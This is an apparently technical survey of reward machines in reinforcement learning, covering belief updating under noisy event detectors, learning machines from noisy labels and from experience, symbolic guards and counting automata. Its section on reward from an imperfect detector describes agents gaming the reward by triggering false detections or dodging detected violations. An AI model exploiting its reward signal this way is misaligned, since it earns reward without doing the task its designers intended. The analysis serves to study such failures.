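A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation o, with probability ω(o | s), instead of the environment state s. The observation may leave some of s unknown. Li and colleagues prove that a task with an uncertain labelling function is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden states are the product states ⟨s, u⟩. The observations depend only on s, so the agent never sees the machine state u directly. At best, it can work out Pr(u | h), the probability of each machine state given the history h of its observations and actions.

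The detector is not part of this POMDP. Its output is a function of the history, which the agent already has, so a better detector can only make a good policy easier to learn and cannot raise the return of the best possible policy.

True labels, by contrast, can contain information that the history lacks, depending on the environment. The mining robot sees its position and its own actions, and the gold is always in the same cells, so with enough training it could learn from the rewards which cells are worth digging. Access to the true labels would not improve its best policy. But a car that cannot see a traffic light cannot learn from training whether the light was red on a particular occasion, so true labels could improve its best policy.

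### Estimating the machine state

Li and colleagues compare three ways to estimate u. The simplest, Naive, takes the detector's most likely label at each step and runs the machine on it, as in the table above. The agent then treats its estimate of the machine state as certain, even when the label was uncertain.

Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a probability b(u) for each machine state. If the detector gives the label σ probability p(σ) at the latest step, the new belief is

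b′(u) = Σ b(u′) p(σ), summed over all pairs (u′, σ) with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

One dig at the 0.3 cell gives b(u₁) = 0.3, which fairly reflects what the robot knows. But if the robot digs there again, the formula adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, and the belief rises to 0.51. After k digs, the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

| Digs at the 0.3 cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in "has gold" under IBU | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
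| Justified belief | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The cell either yields gold every time or never does, so the robot learns nothing new from a second dig. But IBU treats each dig as an independent chance of finding gold.

IBU also cannot correct a belief when better evidence arrives. In a proof, Li and colleagues consider an agent that is equally likely to be in either of two situations. An event is true at every step in one and never true in the other. The first observation is uninformative, so the agent should give probability 0.5 to the event having happened. The second observation reveals that the agent is in the situation without the event, so the probability should fall to 0. But the machine has no transition back from "has happened", so under IBU the belief stays at 0.5 or higher whatever the detector outputs.

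Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) avoids both problems by predicting the machine state directly from the whole history. In the mining task, it is enough to update the belief only on the first dig at each cell. Digging once at each pyrite cell then gives a belief of 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72, and digging again at either cell doesn't change it. In larger environments, the predictor is a recurrent neural network that processes the history step by step and is trained on example histories labelled with the true machine state. Of the three methods, only TDM can represent the correct belief in every POMDP, if its predictor is good enough. In a fully observable environment all three can, because a perfect detector is then possible.

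### Experiments with a given machine

The comparison also covers three larger environments:

- **Traffic Light.** A car fetches a package and drives home, earning 1 at each stage. If it ran a red light, it receives a penalty when it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection.
- **Kitchen.** A robot earns 1 for leaving a house once the dishes, stove and trash are all done. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the robot can only check from inside the kitchen.
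- **Colour Matching.** A simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names and then enter a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

The detectors for these environments were neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels and machine states. The two baselines were an oracle agent that had the true labels and a memory-only agent that had a recurrent network but no reward machine.

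Over 8 runs per method, TDM learned about as fast as the oracle and reached similar final rewards in every environment. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them. The other two methods did well in some environments and badly in others:

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs at the 0.6 pyrite cell and leaves for the depot | digs repeatedly in the same place | digs at several cells |
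| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and finishes the chores | wanders about outside | enters and finishes the chores |
| Colour Matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

In Kitchen, the IBU agent makes the same mistake as with repeated digging. It treats each step outside as a fresh 1/3 chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, its belief is 0.98 for each chore and 0.95 for all three together, although the true probability that all three are done is 1/27, or about 0.04. The Naive agent succeeds there by luck, because it rounds 1/3 down to 0, is certain that no chore is done, and goes inside to check. The same rounding does harm in Traffic Light, where the light is usually not red and the agent therefore assumes that it committed no violation. In Colour Matching, the detectors'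 outputs are least certain when the car is at the edge of a pillar's range, and agents learned to drive closer.

The team also tried the language model GPT-4o as a detector in Traffic Light, without further training. It received a picture of the grid and had to name the colour of the agent's cell. Beliefs under Naive and IBU were nearly as accurate as with the custom-trained detector. The test used recorded runs, and no agent learned a policy with GPT-4o as its detector.

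GPT-4o would be less convenient for TDM because TDM needs a predictor of machine states, not just events. A designer who changes the task has to train a new predictor, even if the events stay the same. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the training data for the predictor to learn.

### What a repeated reading is worth

How much an agent should learn from a repeated reading depends on why the detector makes mistakes. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through an office grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on cells with coffee and on cells without. If it detects coffee, Bayes' rule gives the probability that coffee is really there:

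0.99 × 2/108 ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The sensor is rarely wrong, but coffee is rare too, so about a third of its detections are false. In the example, the agent then walks into a wall twice, staying in the same cell, and the sensor detects coffee each time. IBU raises the belief in "has coffee" from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96.

If the sensor makes the same mistake every time it reads the same cell, the belief should stay at 0.65. If each reading has a fresh chance of error, Bayes' rule gives different answers again:

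| Readings in one cell | Same error each time | Fresh error each time | IBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| coffee, coffee | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| coffee, no coffee | cannot happen | 0.02 | 0.65 |

IBU is overconfident in one case and underconfident in the other, and it does not account for a reading that should almost cancel the first. These errors occur because it treats "there is coffee here now" and "there was coffee here a moment ago" as unrelated facts.

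### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Noise is a bigger problem when the agent also has to learn the reward machine. Methods that assume clean labels require the machine to explain every episode, so a single false label can rule out the correct machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari et al., 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method that can leave some episodes unexplained.

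Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, in failure or unfinished. It turns the uncertain labels of an episode into several definite sequences by drawing each event at random with its estimated probability. ILASP, a logic-based learning program, then searches for the machine with the lowest total penalty. Every rule in the machine adds to the penalty, and so does every sequence for which the machine gives the wrong outcome. Likely sequences are drawn more often and count for more. While the agent learns a policy, it tracks its machine state with IBU. When its beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the true outcomes, ILASP searches for a new machine.

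The trade-off between size and accuracy can prevent the program from ever settling on a correct machine. In an example from the 2026 paper, the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B, each extra arrow adds a penalty of 6, and the penalties for unexplained sequences add up to 10. When successes at A and B have equal weight, ignoring one of them adds a penalty of only 5, which is less than the penalty for an extra arrow, so the program selects a machine that accepts only A. When successes at B become more common, it switches to a machine that accepts only B, and it can keep alternating forever. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because each switch needs exponentially more episodes than the last.

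The 2024 experiments used the office grid and set the noise by fixing the probability that a detection is correct at 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Because two of the 108 cells have coffee, even a value of 0.5 means the sensor is wrong on only about 2% of steps, though that is still about nine errors in 500 steps.

When noise affected only the first event the task needs (or both coffee and mail when the agent had to fetch both), agents that learned their reward machines often matched agents with handcrafted ones. The exceptions were the coffee-and-mail task at 0.5 and the patrol through A, B, C and D at 0.8 and 0.5. When noise affected the coffee, office and decoration sensors together, learning did not finish within 24 hours at 0.5, and the lowest practical value was about 0.75.

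The method keeps probabilities because thresholding, which accepts an event if its probability exceeds a fixed value, is sensitive to the value chosen. In a comparison where every detection had a probability of 0.8, the agent accepted them all and did well with a threshold of 0.7, but rejected them all and learned nothing with a threshold of 0.9.

The 2026 paper replaces the table of values with neural networks, so the method also works in the water world with its bouncing balls. The main results, again with noise only on the first event or events needed, are learning curves at sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8:

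| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that ignores noise | Recurrent network without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee; coffee and mail | solved at all levels | solved only without noise | not solved reliably |
| patrol A, B, C, D | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | solved only without noise | not solved |
| touch red, green, blue | solved at all levels | good only without noise | much slower |
| touch red, green, blue, cyan | solved at all levels | failed at all levels | no progress |

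The noise-blind learner failed on the four-ball task even with perfect sensors, so its failure there is weak evidence about the effects of noise. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure with perfect sensors to a timeout caused by receiving many examples at once.

At a confidence of 0.8, Prob-IRM agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, but did worse with four and failed badly with five. The chance of a successful episode without label errors falls exponentially with the length of the task, so the program has few clean examples to learn from. The search also becomes slow, taking 27% of the running time on average and 75% in the worst case for the four-place patrol at 0.8.

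Another approach is to improve the detector. According to Parać and colleagues, Verginis and colleagues (2024) refine their estimate of the labelling function while learning the reward machine from thresholded labels. This requires each environment state to have the same label in every episode, so it does not work if the coffee machine moves between episodes.

### Training the detector through the machine

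If the task is known but nobody has labelled any images, the reward machine can help train a detector. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) combines this training with reinforcement learning. According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), the design represents the machine as matrices and assigns probabilities to events, machine states and rewards. A neural network estimates the events from an image, and the matrices convert its estimates into a predicted reward. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual rewards. Umili and colleagues report that their agents outperform deep reinforcement learning that cannot use knowledge of the task.

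Rewards do not always contain enough information to identify the events. If the task is to fetch coffee and mail in either order, swapping the two events does not change the rewards, so the network might learn to label coffee as mail and mail as coffee. The mistake would do no harm until someone reused the detector for a task that needs only coffee. Umili and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that analyses which events a network can learn from a given task, and report that it is about a thousand times more efficient than baseline techniques.

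### Reward from an imperfect detector

In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents received true rewards during training. The detector affected only their beliefs, so a robot that delivered pyrite earned nothing, even if it believed the pyrite was gold. Outside a simulator, a designer may have no source of true rewards and may have to compute rewards from the detector's output. The agent then earns more by getting the detector to output the rewarded labels, whether or not the events happen.

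If the mining robot's reward at the depot were its belief in "has gold", ten digs at the 0.3 cell would earn 0.97 under IBU, even though the robot would be carrying only pyrite. With γ = 0.99, ten is the best number of digs at that cell, because an eleventh would raise the reward by less than the extra delay would reduce it. TDM would remove the gain from repetition, but a single dig at the 0.6 cell would still earn 0.6 without any gold. Even a detector that is right on average can be exploited, because the agent chooses where to dig and can learn to go every time to nearby cells that the detector overrates.

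Missed violations are just as useful to the agent. In Traffic Light, the Naive labels never show a red light while the car is reversing. If the penalty depended on those labels, the agent could reverse through the intersection without penalty, and an optimal policy would do so whenever it saved time. The agent in the tomato gridworld exploits a detector in the same way, but it uses the bucket to interfere with its own view.

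Prob-IRM does compute its training reward from beliefs. At each step, the agent receives

r = [b′(success) − b(success)] − [b′(failure) − b(failure)]

where b is the belief before the step and b′ the belief after it. Any action that raises the belief in success therefore pays, including one that triggers a false detection. True outcomes provide some protection. If an agent ended an unfinished episode with a belief of 0.97 in success, the disagreement score would be −ln 0.03 ≈ 3.5, and an average above 0.6 triggers a new search for a machine. But the search changes only the machine and leaves the detector as it was.

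In one of the 2026 experiments, belief in success rose without cause. With noise on all three sensors in the coffee task, the handcrafted machine did worse than the learned one. The handcrafted machine's start state has an arrow straight to success for a label with both coffee and office, and small probabilities of that label added up over the episode. An episode stops once the belief that it is over reaches 0.5, so some stopped too early. By the formula above, the agent also received reward for this rise in belief. Belief in success built up more slowly in the learned machine.

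Parac and colleagues acknowledge that IBU overestimates repeated readings and report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. However, those experiments were not designed to find exploitation. Most used sensors with fixed error rates, so no location made the detector easier to fool. One test used trained classifiers, whose errors can depend on the agent's position. The decoration classifier was the weakest, with an average F1 score of 0.59 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is the best value). Agents with learned and handcrafted machines both learned suboptimal policies, but the paper does not examine whether they had learned to seek out false detections. The 2024 paper leaves deliberate attacks on the labels to future work, and Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work.

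## The cookie task and learning the machine and its variables from experience

Most of the methods so far start from a reward machine that a person, a planner or a language model has written. An agent can also build one from its own experience, and may need to even when the reward is simple. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the cookie domain. An orange, a blue and a green room open onto a hallway. When the agent presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the blue or the green room. When the agent reaches the cookie, it eats it, earns a reward of 1, and can then press the button again. If it presses the button while a cookie is still there, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random.

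The agent sees only the room it is in. The hallway looks the same whether or not the agent has already checked the blue room, but if it found that room empty, it should go to the green one.

### Three machines with the same reward

The events in the cookie domain are the colour of the agent's room, whether a cookie is in that room, whether the agent has just pressed the button, and whether it has just eaten a cookie. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three reward machines over these events. All three output 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise.

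| Number of states | What the machine state tells the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing |
| 3 | whether to press the button, check the blue room or go to the green room |
| 4 | whether there is no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room or a cookie in the blue room |

The smallest machine that reproduces the reward has only one state, so it gives the agent no memory. The three-state machine is enough for an optimal policy, but a program that tried to find it by searching for the machine with the best policy would have to work out an optimal policy for every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues consider that too much computation.

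They look instead for a machine whose state helps to predict what the agent will see next. They call a machine perfect if, for every history the agent can have,

Pr(o′, r | history, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, u, a),

where o is the current observation, u the machine state, a the action, and o′ and r the next observation and reward. The machine with four states satisfies this condition. The paper proves that an optimal policy based on o and u is then as good as any policy based on the whole history. It also proves that, with suitable events, a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can only ever hold finitely many different beliefs about the hidden state. In the cookie domain there are four such beliefs about the cookie, one for each machine state. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) later reused the domain and this machine, with a separate action for eating that leaves crumbs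 in the room.

### Choosing a machine by its predictions

Predicting full observations would be costly, especially if they are images, so the search only considers which labels can follow which. It first removes immediate repetitions, so that eight steps in the hallway count as one. For each machine state u and label σ, it then collects the set N(u, σ) of labels that came next in the recorded episodes. Each step adds log |N(u, σ)| to the machine's cost, and the search looks for the machine with the lowest total. For an agent in the hallway, the costs are:

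| Machine state | Labels that can come next | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| the only state of the smallest machine | orange, blue, green, blue with cookie, green with cookie | log 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| no cookie | orange, blue, green | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| cookie in an unknown room | all five | log 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| cookie in the green room | orange, blue, green with cookie | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| cookie in the blue room | orange, green, blue with cookie | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |

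The four-state machine scores better because it rules out two of the five labels whenever the agent knows where the cookie is or that there is none.

The best search method in the paper was simple. It starts from a random machine, tries every change to a single transition, keeps the best one, and repeats until no change helps, then starts again from a new random machine. On the largest data sets, with a million steps, it found better machines in ten minutes than two commercial optimisation programs did in the same time.

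The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps to collect data. It then learns a machine and a policy for it. If the agent later sees a label that the machine had ruled out, it adds the episode to its data and searches again. When it finds a machine that scores better, it discards its policy and learns a new one.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method in the cookie domain and two others with the same floor plan. In the symbol domain, a sign in the orange room shows which symbol the agent has to visit elsewhere. In the 2-keys domain, the agent has to find two keys, carrying only one at a time, and open two doors to reach a coffee. They compared the method with three algorithms that used recurrent networks (A3C, ACER and PPO) and a Q-learning network given the last ten observations. All four also received the events.

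The agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, agents that shared experience between machine states learned considerably better policies than those that did not. The competitors made little progress in any domain, although the comparison favoured them: the paper plots their best result at each point, but the median of 30 runs for the new method. However, the competitors were algorithms from 2015 to 2017, and the three environments were small and designed to require this kind of memory.

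The search can miss changes that affect probabilities but not which labels are possible. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a room where an invisible force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up. A button switches the force off, so the agent should press it before going for the cookie. A perfect machine would need only two states, force on and force off. But the same labels can follow in both states, so separating them does not improve the search's objective, and the search may never find this machine.

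### The smallest machine that explains the rewards

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the observed rewards. In the cookie domain, that machine would have only one state and be useless. The criterion makes more sense when the agent can see the full environment state and only has to remember its progress on the task.

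Their agent starts with a guessed reward machine, such as one that always outputs 0, and learns a policy for it with QRM. After each episode, it compares the rewards it received with those the guessed machine gives for the same labels. If they differ, the agent stores the episode as a counterexample and replaces its guess with the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards of all the counterexamples so far.

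Suppose an agent with the coffee task starts on a bare cell between the coffee machine and the office.

| Episode | Labels | Rewards | Smallest machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetches coffee and delivers it | {coffee}, ∅, {office} | 0, 0, 1 | one state, the office always earns 1 |
| walks into a wall, then enters the office | ∅, {office} | 0, 0 | two states, with two possible rules |
| enters the office directly | {office} | 0 | two states, coffee has to come first |

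After the second episode, one state is no longer enough, because the label {office} has earned both 1 and 0. With two states, two rules fit the data equally well. Under the correct rule, the machine changes state when the agent gets coffee, and entering the office earns 1 only after that. Under the other rule, the machine changes state at every step, and entering the office earns 1 on odd-numbered steps. This rule ignores the coffee, but it fits because the agent reached the office on step 3 in the first episode and on step 2 in the second. An agent that chose this rule would discover its mistake in the third episode, when it enters the office on step 1 and earns nothing.

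The three episodes still leave parts of the reward machine undetermined. For example, a second visit to the coffee machine might move the reward machine back to its initial state, as if the agent had returned the cup. The agent can test this by trying it, but it can never learn what the label {coffee, office} should do, because no cell on this map has both. Xu and colleagues point out that several reward machines can encode the same reward function. These machines agree on all label sequences that the environment can produce but may differ on others. The differences matter only if someone uses the learned machine in a building with a coffee machine inside the office, where its output for that label would be arbitrary.

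Xu and colleagues prove that the agent almost surely learns an equivalent machine and an optimal policy in the limit if its episodes last at least 2^(m+1) × (n + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and n the number of machine states. This minimum is 47 steps for the three cells above with a two-state machine, and about 3 × 10³³ steps for the 108-cell office grid with the four-state coffee machine. Shorter episodes can evidently be enough, since the agents in the experiments learned the office tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps.

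Finding the smallest machine is also hard, because deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits the data is NP-complete, and no efficient general algorithm is known. A logic solver can search for a machine with one state, then two, and so on, but this becomes too slow for large problems. The experiments therefore used a faster method. It starts with a separate state for every prefix of the stored episodes and merges states as long as the machine still reproduces the rewards. The convergence proof does not cover this method, because the result may not be the smallest machine. To save more time, the agent keeps the learned Q-values of any state that has an equivalent in the new machine, so it does not have to start again after every revision.

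One of the tasks was to drive a car across a residential area. On an ordinary road, the car has to stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection. On a priority road, it must not stop. The results are from 10 runs per task or group of tasks:

| Task | Agent that infers the machine | Two baselines |
|---|---|---|
| driving | optimal within 100,000 steps | almost no reward after up to 2 million steps |
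| four office tasks | optimal within 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| four Minecraft-like tasks | optimal within 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

The two baselines were a hierarchical learner and Q-learning with an extra bit for each event that records whether it has occurred so far. In the driving task, these bits record that the car has stopped somewhere but not whether it stopped at the latest intersection, so the Q-learning baseline lacks the memory the task needs. In one typical driving run, the final machine differed from the one that generated the rewards but was equivalent to it on every label sequence that could occur.

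The method assumes correct labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) extends it to an uncertain labelling function, which raises the same problems as the gold mining task.

### Noisy rewards

Xu and colleagues' method also assumes that the same labels always earn the same rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* gives a mining example in which they do not. The agent fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market, where the price depends on the ore's purity and on demand. The same sequence of labels might earn 0.95 one time and 1 another, and an ordinary reward machine cannot output both for the same sequence. If the labels of two episodes differ in some irrelevant way, the search can fit the difference in price by adding states, so the machine grows to fit noise.

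A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Its transitions are deterministic, unlike those of the probabilistic machine for the unreliable coffee. To infer a stochastic reward machine, the agent needs to know a bound ε on the noise in the rewards. A machine fits an episode if every observed reward is within ε of the mean of the distribution the machine outputs at that step.

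Suppose gold sells for between 0.9 and 1.1, platinum sells for between 1.0 and 1.2, and ε is 0.1. An agent that has sold gold for 1.0 and platinum for 1.1 can explain both prices with a single average of 1.05, so the smallest machine does not distinguish the metals. Once it has sold gold for 0.92 and platinum for 1.18, no single average is within 0.1 of both prices, so the machine needs separate states.

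This can fail if one distribution lies inside another. If one outcome earns between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1, then ε is 0.5, and every reward from both is within ε of an average of 0.5. The method therefore assumes that any two distributions that fit within a single range of width 2ε have the same average. The agent doesn't have to learn the shape of each distribution, because machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policies. In two case studies, the method outperformed both existing inference methods and a simpler approach that averages out the noise.

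### Learning the events from an expert's movements

All of these methods start from events that somebody has defined. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the labelling function together with the machine, without seeing labels or rewards. Their data come from an expert that already performs the task well. They know how actions change the environment and, for each cell and each path leading to it, the probability of each action the expert might take.

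Suppose the expert is a robot that patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order. In one cell it usually turns left if it has just come from A and right if it has just come from C. Its position is the same both times, so the machine state must be different. In general, if the expert behaves differently in the same cell after two different paths, those paths must lead to different machine states. A logic solver looks for a labelling function and a transition function that satisfy all these constraints, and an existing method can then recover the rewards.

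On a 4 × 4 grid, paths of up to nine steps were enough to recover the patrol machine and the four groups of cells. The solver found 36 solutions, all the same machine with different names, because there are six ways to name the machine states other than the initial one and six ways to name the labels other than that of the first cell. The data contain no names, so no method could narrow the solutions down further. Shehab and colleagues prove that, in general, paths longer than |S| × u² steps add no further constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. With 16 cells and four machine states, the limit is 256 steps.

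Even nine steps gave 414 million pairs of paths, which took up about 25 GB. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed an active version that chooses which longer paths to ask about. It looks for pairs of paths that lead to the same machine state in about half of the remaining candidate machines and to different states in the rest. If the expert behaves differently after the two paths, this rules out the candidates in which they lead to the same state. If the expert behaves the same, no candidates can be eliminated, because an expert may act alike in two different machine states.

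For the patrol, the active version started with six-step paths and 1,152 candidates. When it compared 200 candidates at a time, 96.6% of the 30 trials had narrowed the candidates to the correct 36 by the time the paths were 13 steps long. Randomly chosen pairs left 378 candidates on average. The active version needed 0.15 GB for the pairs and about 59 minutes of computing time, while the exhaustive version took about two hours. In a second task, with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, the active version compared 100 candidates at a time and found the correct solutions in all 15 trials by a path length of 12 steps.

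These results assume exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities, which in practice would have to be estimated from a limited number of demonstrations. The method also needs an expert that can already do the task, so it would not help an agent learning a new task from its own rewards.

### Conditions on raw observations

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labelling function. Each transition in a symbolic reward machine has a guard, a condition on the observation itself, such as "x is at least 5 and less than 6". The agent learns the machine from observations and rewards, using the same cycle of guesses and counterexamples as Xu and colleagues.

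The method has two versions. In one, the user supplies a list of possible guards and the solver chooses among them. In the other, the user supplies only a template, and the solver also fills in the numbers. The experiments use a box template, which sets an interval for each number in the observation, or its complement, which covers everything outside the box. The solver first looks for a one-state machine that fits all the counterexamples, then a two-state machine, and so on. The user still has to limit the number of guards per state.

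One task is to visit two places in an office and return to the start, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The agent observes its position (x, y) as either whole numbers or continuous values.

| Guards | Positions | Policy | Learned machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplied | whole numbers | optimal | equivalent to the true one |
| supplied | continuous | good but not optimal | equivalent to the true one |
| learned | whole numbers | optimal | equivalent at all whole-number positions |
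| learned | continuous | good but not optimal | slightly wrong boundaries |

In the last case, the boundaries of the first target were wrong by at most about 0.002. An agent could stop within this margin and receive a different reward than the learned machine predicts, but this had little effect on its performance. Krug and Neider attribute the imperfect policies in continuous environments to the neural networks, since agents that had the true machine from the start did not reach the optimum in those environments either. Q-learning without memory did badly, and so did a neural network that saw the last 100 states.

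The agents also learned a version of the Mountain Car task, in which a car must reach the top of a hill on the right, return to the valley almost at a standstill, and then climb a hill on the left. In all these environments, each observation is one or two meaningful numbers, such as a position and a speed, so boxes suit them well. The convergence proof requires that the template can express the true guards. A box could not exactly describe a circular area around a target, and an interval for each pixel of a camera image would be a poor way to recognise a coffee machine.

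### A variable that the agent can influence

A program can also look for events that would be useful for the agent to bring about. *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis* (Herlau and Larsen, 2022) learns a single yes-or-no variable Z in the DoorKey environment, where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. A neural network gives the probability that Z becomes true in each environment state, and Z counts as true for an episode if it becomes true at any step. Training should make Z mean something like "the agent has opened the door".

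The method uses two policies. Policy a tries to maximise the return Y. Policy b tries to make Z true and then hands over to policy a. The network learns to maximise the natural indirect effect, a measure from causal statistics of how much the choice of policy affects the return by way of Z:

(E[Y | Z = 1, a] − E[Y | Z = 0, a]) × (P(Z = 1 | b) − P(Z = 1 | a))

The first factor is large if policy a earns more in episodes where Z is true. The second is large if an agent that aims for Z achieves it more often than one that aims only for the return. Suppose a half-trained policy a opens the door in 40% of episodes and reaches the goal, for a reward of 1, in 75% of those. With invented numbers for policy b, three possible variables compare as follows:

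| Z | First factor | Second factor | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened the door | 0.75 − 0 | 0.9 − 0.4 | 0.375 |
| reached the goal | 1 − 0 | 0.3 − 0.3 | 0 |
| visited an irrelevant corner | 0.3 − 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 | 0 |

Reaching the goal predicts the reward perfectly, but if policy b aimed for it, policy b would have the same aim as policy a and do no better. The corner is easy to reach but has no effect on the reward. Opening the door is useful and easier than the whole task.

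Herlau and Larsen prove that their estimates of the terms in the formula converge, and report that the method finds meaningful variables in a simulated environment. But the formula has two weaknesses. Once policy a opens the door in every episode, the second factor cannot be positive, so the measure can identify the door only while the agent is still learning. The first factor compares episodes in which Z happened with those in which it did not, which is not the same as setting Z from outside. If some mazes are easier, the agent will open the door and reach the goal more often in those mazes, and the formula will overstate the door's effect. Herlau and Larsen acknowledge that the indirect effect cannot be estimated in general and that their formula depends on a particular causal diagram.

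Their variable works like a reward machine with two states, "not yet" and "done". Policy b acts in the first state and policy a in the second. Longer tasks would need several such variables and some way to represent their order.

### Reading a learned machine

A learned machine can show people the steps of a task and how its reward works when nobody has written the rule down, an advantage that Krug and Neider emphasise. A guard such as "5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6" is also the exact condition that the machine tests, whereas a reader who sees the event "office" has to trust that the labelling function detects offices correctly.

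But the guard does not refer to an office, so the reader has to look at a map to find out what is there. The patrol machine of Shehab and colleagues has unnamed groups of cells, which are easy to interpret on a 16-cell grid but would be harder to interpret in a large building. Herlau and Larsen's variable is the output of a neural network, so somebody has to watch when it becomes true and guess what it means.

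Even with familiar events, a machine that fits the data may be hard to read. Toro Icarte and colleagues allowed up to ten states in the cookie domain and did not penalise unnecessary ones, so a learned machine could have ten states even though the four-state machine describes everything the agent needs to know. On their largest data sets, raising the limit from five states to ten lowered the average cost only from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7, so the additional states hardly improved the predictions.

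A search for the smallest machine avoids this problem but may leave out things a reader would expect. In one machine that Krug and Neider's method learned for the office task, the transition with the reward of 10 leads back to the state it came from. The episode always ends at that point, so the agent never saw what would happen next, and the solver did not need to add a final state. In an environment where episodes continue, the machine would give the agent 10 for every further step at the start position.

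## Counting tasks, lotteries and what a reward machine cannot express

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, which limits the rewards it can output. In the general form, one machine state is enough for any Markovian reward. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a machine can also express a non-Markovian reward if it depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, but not if it depends on something regular expressions cannot describe, such as how many times the agent has reached a particular environment state.

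### Returning as many bottles as you took

Suppose an agent takes bottles from a crate, one at a time, and later puts bottles back. The episode ends when it rings a bell. It should then receive a reward of 1 if it has returned exactly as many bottles as it took, and 0 otherwise. The events are "take", "return" and "bell", and the environment state does not show how many bottles are missing.

No reward machine can express this task. Suppose a machine with k states could, and consider k + 1 runs in which the agent takes 0, 1, 2, …, k bottles. There are more runs than states, so two runs, with i and j bottles taken (i < j), must leave the machine in the same state. In both runs, the agent then returns i bottles and rings the bell. The labels are identical from then on, so the machine gives both runs the same reward, but the run that took i bottles should earn 1 and the run that took j should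 earn 0.

If the counts 2 and 3 lead to the same state, an agent can take three bottles, return two and still earn the reward.

Some tasks that involve counts don't need a counter in the machine, because the return already adds up the rewards. For example, a one-state machine could give a reward of −1 for each bottle the agent takes and +1 for each bottle it brings back. Without discounting, the total reward is 0 if the agent brings back every bottle, and it falls by 1 for each missing bottle. But the agent could get a positive total by bringing in bottles from elsewhere, so these rewards don't express the task of bringing back exactly as many bottles as were taken.

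A reward machine can express the original task if the number of bottles has a fixed maximum. If the crate holds N bottles, the machine needs N + 1 non-terminal states, one for each possible number of missing bottles. A crate of 24 needs 25 states, which makes the Q-table 25 times as large as with a single state. A time limit also sets a maximum, because an agent with 100 steps can take at most 100 bottles. The practical problem is therefore usually size, since someone has to write and check all the states. A machine for 24 bottles also does not work for a crate of 30.

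### Adding counters

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. Each transition depends on the machine state, the label and whether each counter is at 0, and it can add a fixed amount to a counter or subtract one. The bottle task needs only one non-terminal state and one counter c:

| Event | Counter | Effect | Reward |
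|---|---|---|---|
| take | any value | c rises by 1 | 0 |
| return | above 0 | c falls by 1 | 0 |
| return | 0 | end, too many returned | 0 |
| bell | 0 | end | 1 |
| bell | above 0 | end | 0 |

This works for a crate of any size. With two counters, an automaton can simulate any Turing machine, so it can express any reward that a program could compute from the labels.

The agent still has to learn values for every combination of environment state, machine state and counter values. In an episode of 100 steps, a counter that rises by at most 1 per step has 101 possible values, and two such counters have 10,201 combinations. An ordinary reward machine for the same episodes would need one state for each combination, so counters make the machine shorter to describe but don't reduce how much the agent has to learn.

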